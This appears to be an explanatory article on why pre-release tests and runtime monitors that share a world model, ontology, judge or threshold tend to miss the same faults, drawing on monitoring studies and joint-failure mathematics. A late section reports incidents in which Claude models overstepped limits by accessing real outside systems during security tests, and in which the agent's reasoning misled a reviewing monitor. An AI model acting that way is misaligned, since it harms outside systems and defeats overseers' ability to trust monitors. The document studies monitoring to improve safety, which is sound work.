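Small differences in the table may be noise. GPT-5.6-Terra's safe success in the household tasks was 5.5 points lower when the world model was available, but the agent never consulted it, so forecasts cannot have caused the drop. The gains in workflow safety are more convincing because they all point in the same direction, but agents under compulsory checks used about 6.3 times as many tokens, the units of text that a language model processes.

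Zhao and colleagues also tested the forecasts separately from the agents. They gave seven prediction models the beginning of a recorded run and had them predict whether a later action would be risky, looking up to six actions ahead in the workflows and three in the household tasks. The most relevant measure is recall, the share of risky actions that the predictor flags. For several models, recall fell sharply after the first action, while overall accuracy did not, because most actions are harmless. If 5 actions in 100 are risky, a predictor that labels every action safe is 95 per cent accurate and has a recall of zero.

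Part of the decline comes from the test itself, because predicting the risk of the fifth action requires a model to guess both what the agent will do and what the consequences will be. Monitors face the same difficulty in use, so the low recall is still a problem for anyone relying on a monitor to catch delayed harm.

### Scrambled forecasts and safer scores

Zhao and colleagues deliberately damaged the forecasts by replacing each explanation with unrelated text, for example about folders in a workspace. With Qwen3.5-27B as the agent and compulsory checks in place, the safety score rose from 85.1 to 88.6, while completion fell from 82.4 to 71.9. The monitor kept its original risk judgement, so it could still block dangerous actions, but the agent received no useful explanation of why.

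They then reversed the monitor's risk judgement, so that it blocked actions it would have allowed and allowed those it would have blocked. The safety score rose again, to 90.1, but completion fell to 13.7. Under the same treatment, Gemini scored 100 for safety and completed 4.7 per cent of its work. An agent that can hardly act breaks few rules, so a developer who saw only the safety score could mistake a monitor with reversed judgements for an excellent one.

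In another condition, the team ran each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment and gave the agent and the monitor the real result instead of a forecast. Gemini's safety score rose from 72.2 to 82.4, but the scores of Qwen and GLM barely changed, which suggests that wrong forecasts were not the main problem for those two models. The immediate result of an action doesn't show what it leads to several steps later, and the agent or the monitor may also misuse a correct result.

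In one household run that illustrates such misuse, the world model had the facts right but the risk judgement was wrong. The agent had to pour water into a mug beside a live power strip. The monitor blocked the action and recommended switching off the strip, which the simulation did not allow. When the agent proposed pouring again, the predictor still noted the live strip but rated the risk at 0.45, partly because pouring was the point of the task. That was below the blocking threshold of 0.7, so the monitor allowed the action and the run failed its safety check.

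Forecasts can also give false reassurance. In one workflow run, an agent consulted the world model before submitting a compliance report because filing could not be undone. The model forecast zero risk, the agent filed the report, and the benchmark recorded a violation of an access rule.

### Sharing between the agent and its predictor

In the main experiments, each agent and its predictor used the same language model. Zhao and colleagues then kept Qwen3.5-27B as the agent and used Gemini-3.7-Flash or DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the predictor. If sharing a model gives the agent and its monitor the same blind spots, a different predictor might help more.

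Compulsory checks raised Qwen's safety score by 8.3 points when Qwen predicted the results of its own actions, by 2.7 points when Gemini predicted them and by 3.7 points when DeepSeek did. This is weak evidence that using the same model as agent and predictor is harmless, because the predictors may differ in ability as well as in origin, and Qwen's score without a predictor ranged from 76.8 to 78.8 across the three comparisons.

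These comparisons vary whether the agent and its predictor share a model, but not whether the pre-deployment test and the monitor do. The benchmark's own checks scored every run, regardless of which model made the forecasts. The team also did not count the faults that got past two checks, so the results cannot show whether reusing a test simulator as a monitor lets more faults past both.

### Comparing predictions with what happened

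A surprise monitor, which checks an action after it has run, needs a score for how wrong the prediction was. The simplest is the prediction error

eₜ = ‖zₜ − ẑₜ‖

where ẑₜ is the predicted state at time t, zₜ is the state inferred from the actual observation, and the double bars mean the distance between them. For a robot with cameras, both are usually compressed numerical codes instead of full images.

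Some agents learn by practising inside a world model, which developers normally discard once training ends. In *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, Domberg and Schildbach (2025) instead kept the model running as such a monitor. They had it predict 16 steps ahead and compared each prediction with the sensor readings. The prediction error rose when they increased gravity by half for a simulated walking figure, when they altered a joint in a simulated robot arm, and when they hit a real drone with a broomstick.

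The monitor detected these events even though it shared a world model with the agent, because the sensor readings came from outside the model. A forecast monitor can read the current state from the real environment, but it can only use the model to predict what an action will do.

The same approach works for software. In *EvoBelief* (2026), a language model predicts the outcome of an agent's proposed action and cites the learned rules behind the prediction. After the action, the model reports whether the prediction matched the result, and ordinary code determines whether the report counts as evidence about a rule. If the 24-hour rule were one of the learned rules, a failed reversal could count against it.

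### Setting the alarm threshold

No world model predicts perfectly, so a surprise monitor needs a threshold that separates ordinary errors from alarming ones. Many researchers set it by conformal prediction, a method that uses scores from past runs to limit the rate of false alarms. Engineers collect n normal runs, calculate a score for each and sort the scores from lowest to highest. To keep the false alarm rate at or below α, they set the threshold at the score in position

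k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean "round up". With 99 normal runs and a target of 5 per cent, k is 95, so the monitor raises an alarm when a new run scores higher than the 95th. For a target of 1 per cent, engineers need at least 99 normal runs, because with fewer the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list.

The guarantee requires the new run to be exchangeable with the earlier ones, meaning that any ordering of the runs would have been equally likely. Worn machinery or a new payment provider breaks this assumption, and calibrating the threshold in the test simulator may break it too. The guarantee also covers only false alarms, so a monitor that gave every run a score of zero would meet it and still miss every fault.

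### A two-armed robot and a dropped cable

Ward, Ho and colleagues tested this kind of monitor on a two-armed robot handling cables in a data centre (*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, 2026). They trained a small world model only on normal runs, so that it would have trouble predicting unusual behaviour. In most of the failures, the robot dropped a cable.

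They compared two scores, the prediction error and the model's variance, which measures its own uncertainty. Their model predicts a range of possible next states instead of a single one, and the variance score is the average width of that range. The monitor can calculate this score before seeing the result, so strictly speaking it isn't a measure of surprise. It is still useful for the same purpose, because a model tends to be less certain in situations unlike its training data.

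The team used 83 normal runs for training and validation and kept back 14 more, using half to set the threshold and half to test it. They also tested nine failed runs. With a target false alarm rate of 15 per cent, and averaging over 32 ways of dividing the 14 normal runs, they obtained these results:

| Score | Failed runs flagged | Normal runs passed | All runs classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
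| Model variance | 95.1% | 87.9% | 92.0% |
| Prediction error | 87.5% | 88.3% | 87.9% |

Ward and colleagues suggest that variance did better because a prediction can match the outcome by luck even in an unfamiliar situation. In one failed run, the variance rose quickly before the robot dropped the cable, which would have given an operator some warning.

The experiment is small: it has nine failures, so one run counts for 11 percentage points, and the 32 divisions reuse the same 14 normal runs. A technician was steering the robot remotely, so the monitor was not watching an autonomous agent. The scoring used the highest smoothed value in each run, wherever it occurred, so the 92.0 per cent measures how often the monitor classified a run correctly, not how often it raised an alarm in time to prevent the failure.

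### When the model is confidently wrong

Variance gives no warning when a model's predictions are wrong but vary little. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, trained a world model on 1,500 runs of a simulated car, then added a slippery zone in which the car moved one and a half times as fast. They measured uncertainty as the disagreement among several predictors trained for the same task. In the zone, the predictors were all wrong in much the same way, so their disagreement stayed below the alarm threshold until the car crashed. The prediction error, however, rose sharply as soon as the car entered the zone.

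This seems to contradict Ward and colleagues, who found variance more reliable. The results probably differ because the types of failure differ. The robot's fumbles were unlike anything in the training data, whereas the slippery zone looked like ordinary road to a model that had never learned about slipping. The 24-hour rule resembles the slippery zone. A refund through the instant-settlement provider looks like any other refund, so nothing about it would raise the model's uncertainty.

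Cao and Bansal also showed how to combine a forecast with surprise. They start with a robot safety filter, a forecast monitor that scores each predicted state with a function V. A low V means the robot may soon be unable to avoid failure. If V for the next predicted state is at or below a threshold, the filter switches control to a cautious backup policy. The robot learns V by practising inside the world model, so a model that predicts harmless outcomes for dangerous actions also makes V too high.

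Their filter therefore replaces V(ẑ) with the lowest value of V among all states within a distance q of the prediction:

V̄ = min V(z), for all z with ‖z − ẑ‖ ≤ q

The distance q grows, up to a fixed maximum, when recent prediction errors have been large, and shrinks when they have been small. As a result, the filter intervenes sooner after a few bad predictions.

Cao and Bansal tried this on a robot arm that had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. They replayed recorded throws, half of them failures, in 480 runs across four filters and three conditions. When they fed the world model out-of-date camera images, their filter prevented twice as many failures as the best competing one. They point out that their method is still reactive and gives no formal guarantee of safety. It needs some visible errors before the dangerous moment. A car may get these on entering a slippery zone, but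 a shop may not get them before an irreversible payment.

### The two monitors on the refund

Suppose the shop runs both kinds of monitor on the world model that contains the 24-hour rule. At 10:00, the agent proposes a second £40 refund for order 71 through provider C.

| Time | What happens | Forecast monitor | Surprise monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Agent proposes the duplicate | Predicts a reversible duplicate and allows it | Has nothing to compare yet |
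| 10:01 | Provider C replies "paid" | Has finished its check | Finds "paid", as predicted |
| 18:00 | Accounts team requests a reversal | Is not involved | Predicted "reversed", finds "refused" and raises an alarm |

The forecast monitor lets the payment through, as before. The surprise monitor, which uses the same model, does expose the error, but only eight hours later, after the £40 has gone. If the agent has paid three more duplicates through provider C by then, the shop loses that money too. The alarm can protect only later payments, and only if someone corrects the world model or restricts refunds through that provider.

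The timing of the alarm depends on what the shop can observe. If provider C replied "paid and settled" at 10:01, a detailed enough model would produce a contradiction within a minute. If the surprise monitor covered only the agent's tool calls, it would not detect the accounts team's failed request and would raise no alarm. If the accounts team had not asked for the money back, there would have been no contradiction to detect.

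Of the two monitors, only the forecast monitor can prevent the first loss from a rare and irreversible action, so an error in its model matters most for such actions. When the same error causes many small losses, a surprise monitor can limit the total. A simple rule, such as one refund per order, would have stopped the duplicate refund with hardly any prediction.

### Faults that cause no surprise

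A surprise monitor reacts to wrong predictions, so it can miss the many faults that are predictable. Suppose the agent refunds customers who have no right to a refund. The world model correctly predicts that £40 will leave the account and that the customer will be pleased, so the monitor raises no alarm. Conversely, Domberg and Schildbach point out that a prediction error doesn't by itself mean danger. Ward and colleagues saw this in a separate simulation where the robot had to push a T-shaped block, and changing only the block's colour raised the model's variance.

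Averaging can also hide a real contradiction. Domberg and Schildbach found that some of their changes were indistinguishable from noise in the overall error but often showed up in individual measurements. A shop's monitor that averaged over every field in a payment record could miss a change in the one field that shows whether the payment is final.

Sometimes a monitor never receives the information it needs to check a rule. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) adds verdicts to the classical three for monitors that observe only some events. One means that the rule's true status is unknown but that this monitor will never detect a violation. It would apply to a refund monitor with no access to reversal requests. The standard "inconclusive" verdict does not distinguish such a monitor from one that could still receive evidence.

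Compression can also remove the evidence. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) shows that a safe state and an unsafe state can have the same compressed code, in which case a safety filter treats them identically. The same problem affects surprise. If the code for a refund leaves out whether the payment is final, the predicted and observed codes can match perfectly while the real outcomes differ. In Cao and Bansal's design, the software that infers the actual state also takes the prediction as an input, so the "observed" state depends partly on the model.

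Finally, a system can notice a contradiction and draw the wrong conclusion. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, by Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, uses surprise to detect faulty sensors in simulated driving and navigation. When an agent has only one sensor and its reading looks badly corrupted, the method rejects the reading and relies on the world model's prediction instead. This is sensible when a camera is dirty, but in the refund case a similar rule could discard provider C's refusal as a faulty reading and leave the payment marked as reversible.

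## How one modelling error reaches both checks

Neither check catches the 24-hour rule because the test and the forecast monitor both use the world model that contains it. Other errors start outside the world model, in a safety rule, a judge, a camera, an alarm threshold or an old test. Some of these can make even a monitor with its own world model fail.

An error causes a joint miss only if it makes the test pass a harmful behaviour and the monitor allow it. Many errors do only one of these. If the simulated customers are always polite, the test may miss a fault that angry messages trigger, but a monitor that checks each payment can still catch it.

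### Missing variables and wrong predictions

A world model omits a variable when it has no place to record something that affects the outcome. Suppose the shop's model stores the amount, date and order number of each refund but not the payment provider. Testers can't write a scenario about the instant-settlement provider, because the simulator has no setting for it. After release, the monitor receives a real refund request that names the provider, but drops the name when converting the request into the model's format.

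Such a model can be right on average but badly wrong for some refunds. If 2 refunds in 100 go through the instant-settlement provider, a model trained on the shop's logs may learn that any refund has a 98 per cent chance of being reversible. The true chance for those 2 is zero. A monitor that blocks a duplicate refund only when the predicted chance falls below 95 per cent will never block one. More data of the same kind would only reinforce the 98 per cent estimate.

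When the dynamics are wrong, the model records the provider but predicts the wrong result. This error is usually easier to find than an omitted variable, because testers can run the same refund through each provider and compare the predictions with the providers' terms. With an omitted variable, somebody first has to realise that the provider matters.

Physical simulators have the same problem. Stanford Law School's *World Foundation Models and the Oversight of Physical AI* lists friction, visibility, object behaviour, sensor noise and human movement as things a simulator may simplify. If the simulated floor is always dry, a robot can pass its tests while carrying loads too fast for a wet floor. A forecast monitor that uses the same simulator will predict that the robot can stop in time.

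The direction of the error also affects how long it lasts. If the model wrongly predicts harm, the test fails good behaviour, the monitor blocks it, and someone complains. If the model wrongly predicts safety, neither check raises an alarm and nobody has a reason to investigate. Developers will therefore tend to correct false predictions of harm and leave false predictions of safety in place, though this is inferred from their incentives rather than measured.

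### One ontology in four places

Both checks can also fail because they apply the same mistaken safety rule, even if the world model predicts every outcome correctly. In Tuan and Sanyal's enterprise framework, published in June 2026, an ontology (a formal description of an industry and its rules) supplies the tests, the judge's criteria, the proposed monitor's safety properties and background for the agent's reasoning, so a mistaken rule in it could affect all four. The safety properties are part of an "operational envelope", which also sets out what the agent may do, which subjects it may deal with and which regulations it must respect.

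US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. If someone enters the threshold in the ontology as $15,000, an agent that relies on the ontology won't report a $12,000 cash deposit. The test generator puts its boundary cases just below and just above $15,000, and the agent handles both as the ontology requires. If a $12,000 deposit appears in another scenario, the judge's criteria don't require a report. At runtime, the monitor checks that the agent eventually reports every transaction above $15,000, so the $12,000 deposit doesn't trigger it.

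A regulation may also be missing altogether. Tuan and Sanyal acknowledge that this "creates a systematic blind spot", and their formula for test coverage makes the gap hard to notice:

coverage = regulations in the ontology that at least one test covers / all regulations in the ontology

A regulation missing from the ontology is also missing from both the numerator and the denominator of the coverage fraction. An ontology that contains 80 of 100 relevant regulations can therefore give a coverage of 100 per cent, above the 95 per cent that the framework would require for certification.

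In their pilot study, Tuan and Sanyal compared four ways of having a language model write tests, which produced a total of 1,800 scenarios. They measured coverage against their checklist of 125 legal requirements, 25 for each of five combinations of industry and country. They also planted 25 faults in the agents' instructions, such as a wrong threshold or a missing regulation. The table shows how many requirements the tests covered, how many faults had a scenario that should reveal them, and how many faults the tests caught when run.

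| Information given to the test writer | Requirements covered | Faults with a suitable scenario | Faults caught when run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's role and industry | 41% | 59% | 48% |
| Role and industry, plus a set of user types | 33% | 57% | 53% |
| Role and industry, plus text extracts from the ontology | 45% | 64% | 57% |
| Role and industry, plus the structured ontology | 48% | 55% | 40% |

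The ontology-based tests had the highest coverage, at 48.3 per cent, but their lead was statistically significant only over the tests based on user types. They caught the fewest faults, at 40 per cent, although Tuan and Sanyal found no significant differences in fault detection. That low figure may be specific to Claude Sonnet 4, which wrote these tests, since ontology-based tests written by two other language models caught 51 and 56 per cent. Even so, a large share of the planted faults would have reached the runtime monitor.

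The coverage figure also has an independence problem. Tuan and Sanyal withheld 30 per cent of the regulatory constraints from the test writer, but they call this precaution a "pseudo-control" because the same author designed both the ontology and the checklist. If he misunderstood or overlooked a regulation, both could contain the mistake, and the coverage score would not reveal it. They had not yet published separate scores for the constraints that the test writer saw and those it did not. Tuan also founded the company that develops the platform.

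The pilot did not test the runtime monitor, which is only a proposal, so it provides no count of joint misses. But the paper describes one real modelling error, from a trial run at a Vietnamese bank. An agent missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list because a conversion rule stripped the accents from Vietnamese names. The framework's simulated tests found the mistake, but a monitor that compared the same stripped names with the list would probably have missed both people.

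### Expected values that move with the fault

A test usually compares a result with an expected value. If both come from the same source, an error in that source can change both in the same way, so they still agree. In *Oracles That Cannot Fail*, Canedo (2026) measured this effect in an air traffic control simulator.

One test checked the holding pattern, an oval that an aircraft flies over a fixed point while it waits to land. The oval's width should be twice the aircraft's turning radius, and the test allowed an error of 6 per cent. Canedo changed a speed in the code from 230 to 200 knots, which made the oval 24 per cent too narrow. The test still passed because it used the simulator's own turning-radius function and the incorrect speed the aircraft was flying to calculate the expected width, which was therefore too narrow as well.

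Canedo made 46 small changes of this kind to the holding-pattern code, and the original tests caught 12 of them. Two corrections to the tests, with no change to the simulator, raised the number to 21. Eight of the nine extra detections came from replacing the aircraft's actual speed with the speed in the published procedure. Most of the remaining changes were missed for other reasons, such as being in functions that the tests never ran.

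Canedo also did the reverse, changing a sound test so that it took its expected value from the code it was testing. The test then no longer detected 4 of the 19 changes in another part of the program. Canedo recorded a prediction before each experiment, which makes the explanation more convincing, but all the results come from one simulator and one author. Common measures of test quality would not have exposed the problem, because they check whether the code under test influences the value being compared, and here it influenced both the actual and expected values.

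A shared world model can play the same role as the turning-radius function. Suppose the shop's test checks that the loss from a simulated refund matches an expected loss, and the world model calculates both. The 24-hour rule makes both zero, so the test passes. A surprise monitor that uses the provider's actual reply doesn't have this problem.

### Code and tests by the same agent

Similarly, an AI agent that misunderstands a specification can write a program and tests that agree with each other but are both wrong. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) makes this argument but reports an experiment in which this failure did not occur.

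Sion and April had Claude Sonnet 5.5 build three small online services and write its own tests. Every finished program passed even the hidden tests, which the builder had not seen, so they measured how good the builder's tests were with 46 seeded faults. Each fault was chosen to pass a small set of visible tests but fail the hidden ones. The builder's tests caught 85.1 per cent of the faults. A second copy of the same model, which started afresh from the specification before looking at the code, caught 95.4 per cent.

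The builder's tests did worse because they were incomplete. For example, under the specification, the key that prevents duplicate payments belonged to the user, not to a single login session. The builder programmed this correctly but never tested it, so its tests missed a seeded fault that tied the key to the session.

The result shows that a fresh look at the specification can help, even from the same model. It doesn't show how often code and tests share a misunderstanding, because the builder made no mistakes that its tests could have confirmed. Sion and April also tried GPT-5.5 as the second tester, and it caught 85.1 per cent, no more than the builder. But they tried only one alternative model, and it may have been worse at the task.

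The experiment had one shared error, in the software that ran the tests. The software never supplied the inputs that some tests needed, which accounted for 282 of the 323 tests that Sion and April first counted as invalid. They discovered the problem because the affected tests failed on correct programs and the builder objected. If the error had made those tests pass every time, nobody would have had a reason to object.

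### Shared judges, cameras and thresholds

Using separate world models does not protect against a mistake in how both checks judge the outcome. Suppose the shop's test and monitor use different world models, both of which correctly predict that a refund through the instant-settlement provider is final, but the same language model judges both predictions. Given "duplicate refund paid, accounts team notified", it wrongly classifies the problem as dealt with. The agent therefore passes its test, and the monitor later allows the real payment.

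Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, give an example in which one of the apparent checks is a person. A maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician with no other information follows it.

Checks can also share a sensor. In Stanford Law School's example, a pallet blocks a camera that a robot's action model and its safety layer both use, so the safety layer may confirm the action model's mistake. If the pre-release test has the same weakness, both checks miss the hazard. Suppose the simulator treats any space the camera can't see as empty, so a robot that drives into hidden spaces passes its tests. In the real warehouse, a person is standing behind the pallet, but the monitor predicts a clear path. A second world model that received the same image would not help if it also treated hidden space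 as empty, but it would stop the robot if it treated that space as possibly occupied.

An alarm threshold can introduce an error into a monitor whose own world model is correct. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) recommend using tests in physical or simulated environments to decide when a runtime monitor should intervene. They say the resulting thresholds are evidence, not formal guarantees.

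Suppose the shop buys a monitor that uses the instant-settlement provider's real terms and gives every payment a risk score from 0 to 1. The shop chooses the threshold by running the monitor in its own simulator, which contains the 24-hour rule. Ordinary payments score below 0.3, duplicates through the instant-settlement provider score 0.6, and payments that cause obvious losses score above 0.8. The simulator records the duplicates as harmless, so the shop sets the threshold at 0.7 to avoid what look like false alarms. After release, the monitor correctly gives a real duplicate a score of 0.6 and lets it through.

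Zheng and colleagues propose using a single symbolic world model, an explicit record of objects, relationships and rules, for testing, formal verification and runtime monitoring. With a shared model, a failed test can show exactly which condition the monitor should look for, and engineers don't have to reconcile several descriptions of the same requirement. The proposal also calls for using failed tests to correct the model, but if an error makes every relevant test pass, there is no failure to prompt a correction.

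### Monitors written from existing tests

Some monitors come directly from tests. *FlyCatcher* (Souza, Lou and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to turn a test for one situation into a runtime checker that covers many. The checker keeps its own record of what the program's state should be and raises an error if the real state differs. FlyCatcher accepts a checker only if a selection of existing tests still passes with the checker switched on. Otherwise, the language model receives the error message and tries again.

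FlyCatcher produced 334 checkers from 400 tests of four large Java systems. When Souza and colleagues ran each system's full set of tests, 300 of the checkers raised no false alarm.

A checker made this way can catch a bug that the original test misses. One test added an item to a list, removed it and checked that the list was empty. It would pass even if a bug made the program report every list as empty. The generated checker kept its own record of the items, so it could detect the bug as soon as the program added the first item.

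However, the acceptance rule preserves any mistaken expectation in the tests. Suppose one of the shop's tests issues a duplicate refund through the instant-settlement provider and passes only if the system marks it as reversible. FlyCatcher would reject a checker that flagged this payment, because the test would fail. It would accept a checker that followed the 24-hour rule, and that checker could then approve the same payment after release. Souza and colleagues count a checker as correct when it agrees with the tests, which is sensible only if the tests are right.

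### How repairs concentrate the hidden faults

Testing changes which faults a monitor has to catch. Developers repair the faults they find, so repeated testing removes faults whose harm appears in the world model and leaves those whose harm does not. If 90 of an agent's 100 faults are visible in the model and testing removes 80 of them, the ten hidden faults go from a tenth of the total to half of the 20 that remain.

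The agent is still safer, because it has 20 faults instead of 100. But the remaining faults are much harder for a monitor with the same world model to catch. A developer who measured the monitor on the original agent would overestimate how many of the remaining faults it will catch. The same is true if the monitor has a different world model with some of the same blind spots.

Narrow repairs make this selection effect stronger. Suppose the world model correctly treats gift-card refunds as irreversible, and a test shows the agent paying them twice. A developer tells the agent to check whether a refund is reversible before paying it again. This stops the duplicate gift-card refunds but not the duplicates through the instant-settlement provider, because the shop's records, like the world model, wrongly mark those refunds as reversible. A rule of one refund per order would have stopped both kinds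 of duplicate, including the one the test could not show.

Training an agent inside the world model may have a larger effect than repairing the agent by hand, because training tries many more behaviours and favours those that score well, including any that score well only because the model is wrong.

### Waymo's foundation model

*Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), published by the driverless-car company Waymo, describes three components built from one world model, the Waymo Foundation Model. The Driver controls the car, the Simulator provides an environment for training and testing the Driver, and the Critic evaluates how well the Driver drives. Waymo adapts the foundation model separately for each component and then trains smaller, faster models to imitate the results, so the components share an origin but are not identical.

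In principle, one error could affect the Driver, the simulator and the Critic. If the foundation model wrongly predicted how cyclists behave on ice, the Driver might pass them too closely, the simulated cyclists might behave as the Driver predicted, and the Critic might rate the manoeuvre as safe. Waymo reports no such case.

In Waymo's account, the Critic analyses driving logs, picks out problems and helps to verify improvements in the Simulator, so it is not a runtime monitor. The closest component to one is a separate onboard validation layer, which checks the paths that the Driver's model generates. The foundation model also produces "signals for trajectory validation", but Waymo doesn't say how far the onboard layer relies on them. Waymo therefore confirms that the Driver, the Simulator and the Critic share a model, but leaves open whether the runtime check shares it too.

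Waymo's Critic reviews logs from real journeys, which give the company a source of correction from outside the model. Waymo says that no amount of simulation can replace this experience. The company had by then driven more than 100 million miles without a human driver and reported over ten times fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers have. A system with a shared foundation model can evidently have a strong safety record, but we can't tell from that record whether separate models would have done better.

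Part of this arrangement is still current. Waymo introduced a new generative world model for simulation in February 2026 (Waymo, 2026), and in August it still described the foundation model as part of its driving system (Waymo, 2026).

### A false assumption of isolation

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. One outside partner had built all the test environments. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The false assumption was in the tests' design and instructions, not in a learned world model.

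Little monitoring was in place that could have relied on this assumption. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company had relied largely on the configuration of the test environment to prevent harm. It monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards. Neither document describes a live monitor that examined the harmful actions and allowed them on the assumption that the environment was isolated.

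Anthropic later ran several monitors on the records of three of the incidents, and one monitor, a language model that reviews an agent's work afterwards, adopted the false belief. In the most serious incident, which involved Claude Mythos 5, it flagged only about 1 per cent of the agent's actions. It treated the actions as permitted because the agent had repeatedly written that its environment was a simulation. When Anthropic removed the agent's reasoning and left the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent of the actions.

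The results of the agent's actions contained evidence that the environment was real. Anthropic showed these results, one at a time, to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79 per cent of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the agent clearly recognised such evidence in about 1 per cent of cases. Anthropic concludes that the agent's reasoning was biased, so it did not simply believe what it had been told.

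Hiding the agent's reasoning from the monitor would not have worked every time. In another incident, the same monitor raised the alarm only because the agent wrote that it had caused harm, and without those remarks the monitor flagged nothing.

Anthropic's pre-release tests had also failed to reveal how serious this behaviour could be, because the company had never tested an agent on a security exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within the permitted limits. One later monitor missed the behaviour too, but it did so because the agent's own account misled it. The case therefore does not show that a shared world model caused both failures.

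Other monitors did better. After the incidents, Anthropic built new ones that can block an action before it runs, and these reliably caught the behaviour. An existing safeguard from its coding product would have blocked 66 per cent of the actions in the Mythos 5 incident and 55 per cent in another, but only 7 per cent in the third. Anthropic suggests that the third incident looked like an ordinary security exercise, which the safeguard had instructions not to block. That exemption is safe only while the exercise stays within its intended boundaries.

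## The probability that both checks miss the same fault

Suppose a pre-release test misses 14 per cent of an agent's faults and a runtime monitor also misses 14 per cent. If a miss by the test doesn't change the chance that the monitor misses the same fault, multiplying the two figures gives the share of faults expected to get past both, 1.96 per cent. When the two checks have the same blind spot, the true share can be several times higher.

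Researchers worked out the mathematics of joint failure in the 1980s, when engineers hoped to make critical software more reliable by having separate teams write versions of the same program. The engineers assumed that the versions would rarely fail together. The same reasoning applies to methods of finding faults and, with one more step, to checks that share a world model.

### Separate teams and difficult inputs

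Programs can fail together even if their authors never communicate, as Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. In their model, each input x has a difficulty θ(x). This is the probability that a program fails on x, if we pick the program at random from all those that programmers might write to the same specification. When two teams work separately, both programs fail on x with probability θ(x)². For a random input, we average these squares:

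P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

Here E means the average over inputs. The term E[θ]² is the probability that both checks would fail if their failures were independent. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. It is never negative, so the actual probability of joint failure is at least E[θ]².

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails 40 per cent of the time, and under another 60 per cent. If the conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall. If the results were independent, both coins would land tails in 25 per cent of tosses. They actually do so in (0.4² + 0.6²)/2, or 26 per cent, because both depend on the same condition, even though neither coin affects the other.

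The gap is small because the difficulty barely varies from input to input. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, give an example where most inputs are easy and a few are hard. One program fails on 0.58 per cent of inputs. If two such programs failed independently, they would both fail on 0.0034 per cent of inputs, but they both fail on 0.37 per cent, 110 times as often. A low failure rate is therefore no evidence of independence. Eckhardt and Lee prove that independence holds only if all inputs that occur in practice are equally difficult.

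In 1989, Littlewood and Miller extended the model to teams that must use different methods, such as different programming languages. Each method then has its own difficulty function, and the covariance of the two functions replaces the variance. The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. In principle, two programs can therefore fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. In their 2001 review, Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming this in a real application.

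*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) uses Eckhardt and Lee's idea to explain why doctors and language models may fail on the same difficult cases. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) examines whether programs written by language models fail independently.

### From programs to checks

*Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) applied the same idea to faults. It considered two ways of finding faults in one program, such as running test cases and inspecting the code. A runtime monitor works after release, but the algebra is the same if we define a miss carefully.

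Let p(i) be the probability that a randomly chosen fault is fault i, so that all the p(i) add up to 1. Let a(i) be the probability that the test misses fault i, and b(i) the probability that the monitor allows the harmful action when the fault occurs. The test's overall miss rate is the weighted average

E[a] = Σ p(i) a(i)

and the monitor's is E[b], calculated in the same way.

The next step assumes conditional independence. Once we know which fault is present, learning that the test missed it must not change the probability that the monitor will miss it. In the refund example, the test might miss the duplicate payment because no simulated customer happened to write twice, while the monitor might miss it because of a random error in one forecast. If such accidents are unrelated, both checks miss fault i with probability a(i)b(i). Averaging over all faults gives

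P(joint miss) = Σ p(i) a(i) b(i) = E[a]E[b] + Cov(a, b)

where

Cov(a, b) = Σ p(i) (a(i) − E[a]) (b(i) − E[b])

The covariance can be nonzero even when the two checks are conditionally independent. In practice we don't know which faults an agent has, so a miss by the test is evidence that the fault is hard to detect. If the same faults are hard for the monitor, the test's miss raises the probability that the monitor will miss the fault too.

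### How much the overlap matters

Suppose each check's world model represents 90 per cent of the possible faults properly and omits something needed to detect the other 10 per cent. Each check misses 5 per cent of the faults its model represents and 95 per cent of those in its blind spot. Its overall miss rate is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 14 per cent. If the two checks have the same blind spot, the joint miss rate is

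0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.95² = 9.25 per cent

In an example with 4,000 equally likely faults, both models represent 3,600 and omit the other 400. The test misses 180 of the represented faults and 380 of the omitted ones. Developers repair the faults the test finds, leaving 560 for the monitor. The monitor misses 9 of the 180 represented faults and 361 of the 380 omitted ones, a total of 370. It therefore misses 66 per cent of the faults that got past the test, although it would miss only 14 per cent of the original 4,000.

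The joint miss rate changes a great deal when the blind spots are the same size but only partly overlap. If they share half of each, 5 per cent of faults are in both blind spots, 5 per cent are only in the test's and 5 per cent are only in the monitor's. The joint miss rate is then 0.05 × 0.95² + 0.10 × 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.05², or 5.2 per cent.

| Share of each blind spot in common | Joint misses | Covariance | Test's misses that the monitor also misses |
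|---|---|---|---|
| All | 9.25% | 0.0729 | 66% |
| Half | 5.20% | 0.0324 | 37% |
| One tenth | 1.96% | 0 | 14% |
| None | 1.15% | −0.0081 | 8% |

If two checks each miss a random tenth of the faults, independently of each other, then on average a tenth of the faults missed by one will also be missed by the other. Multiplying the miss rates assumes this chance level of overlap, which using separate software does not guarantee.

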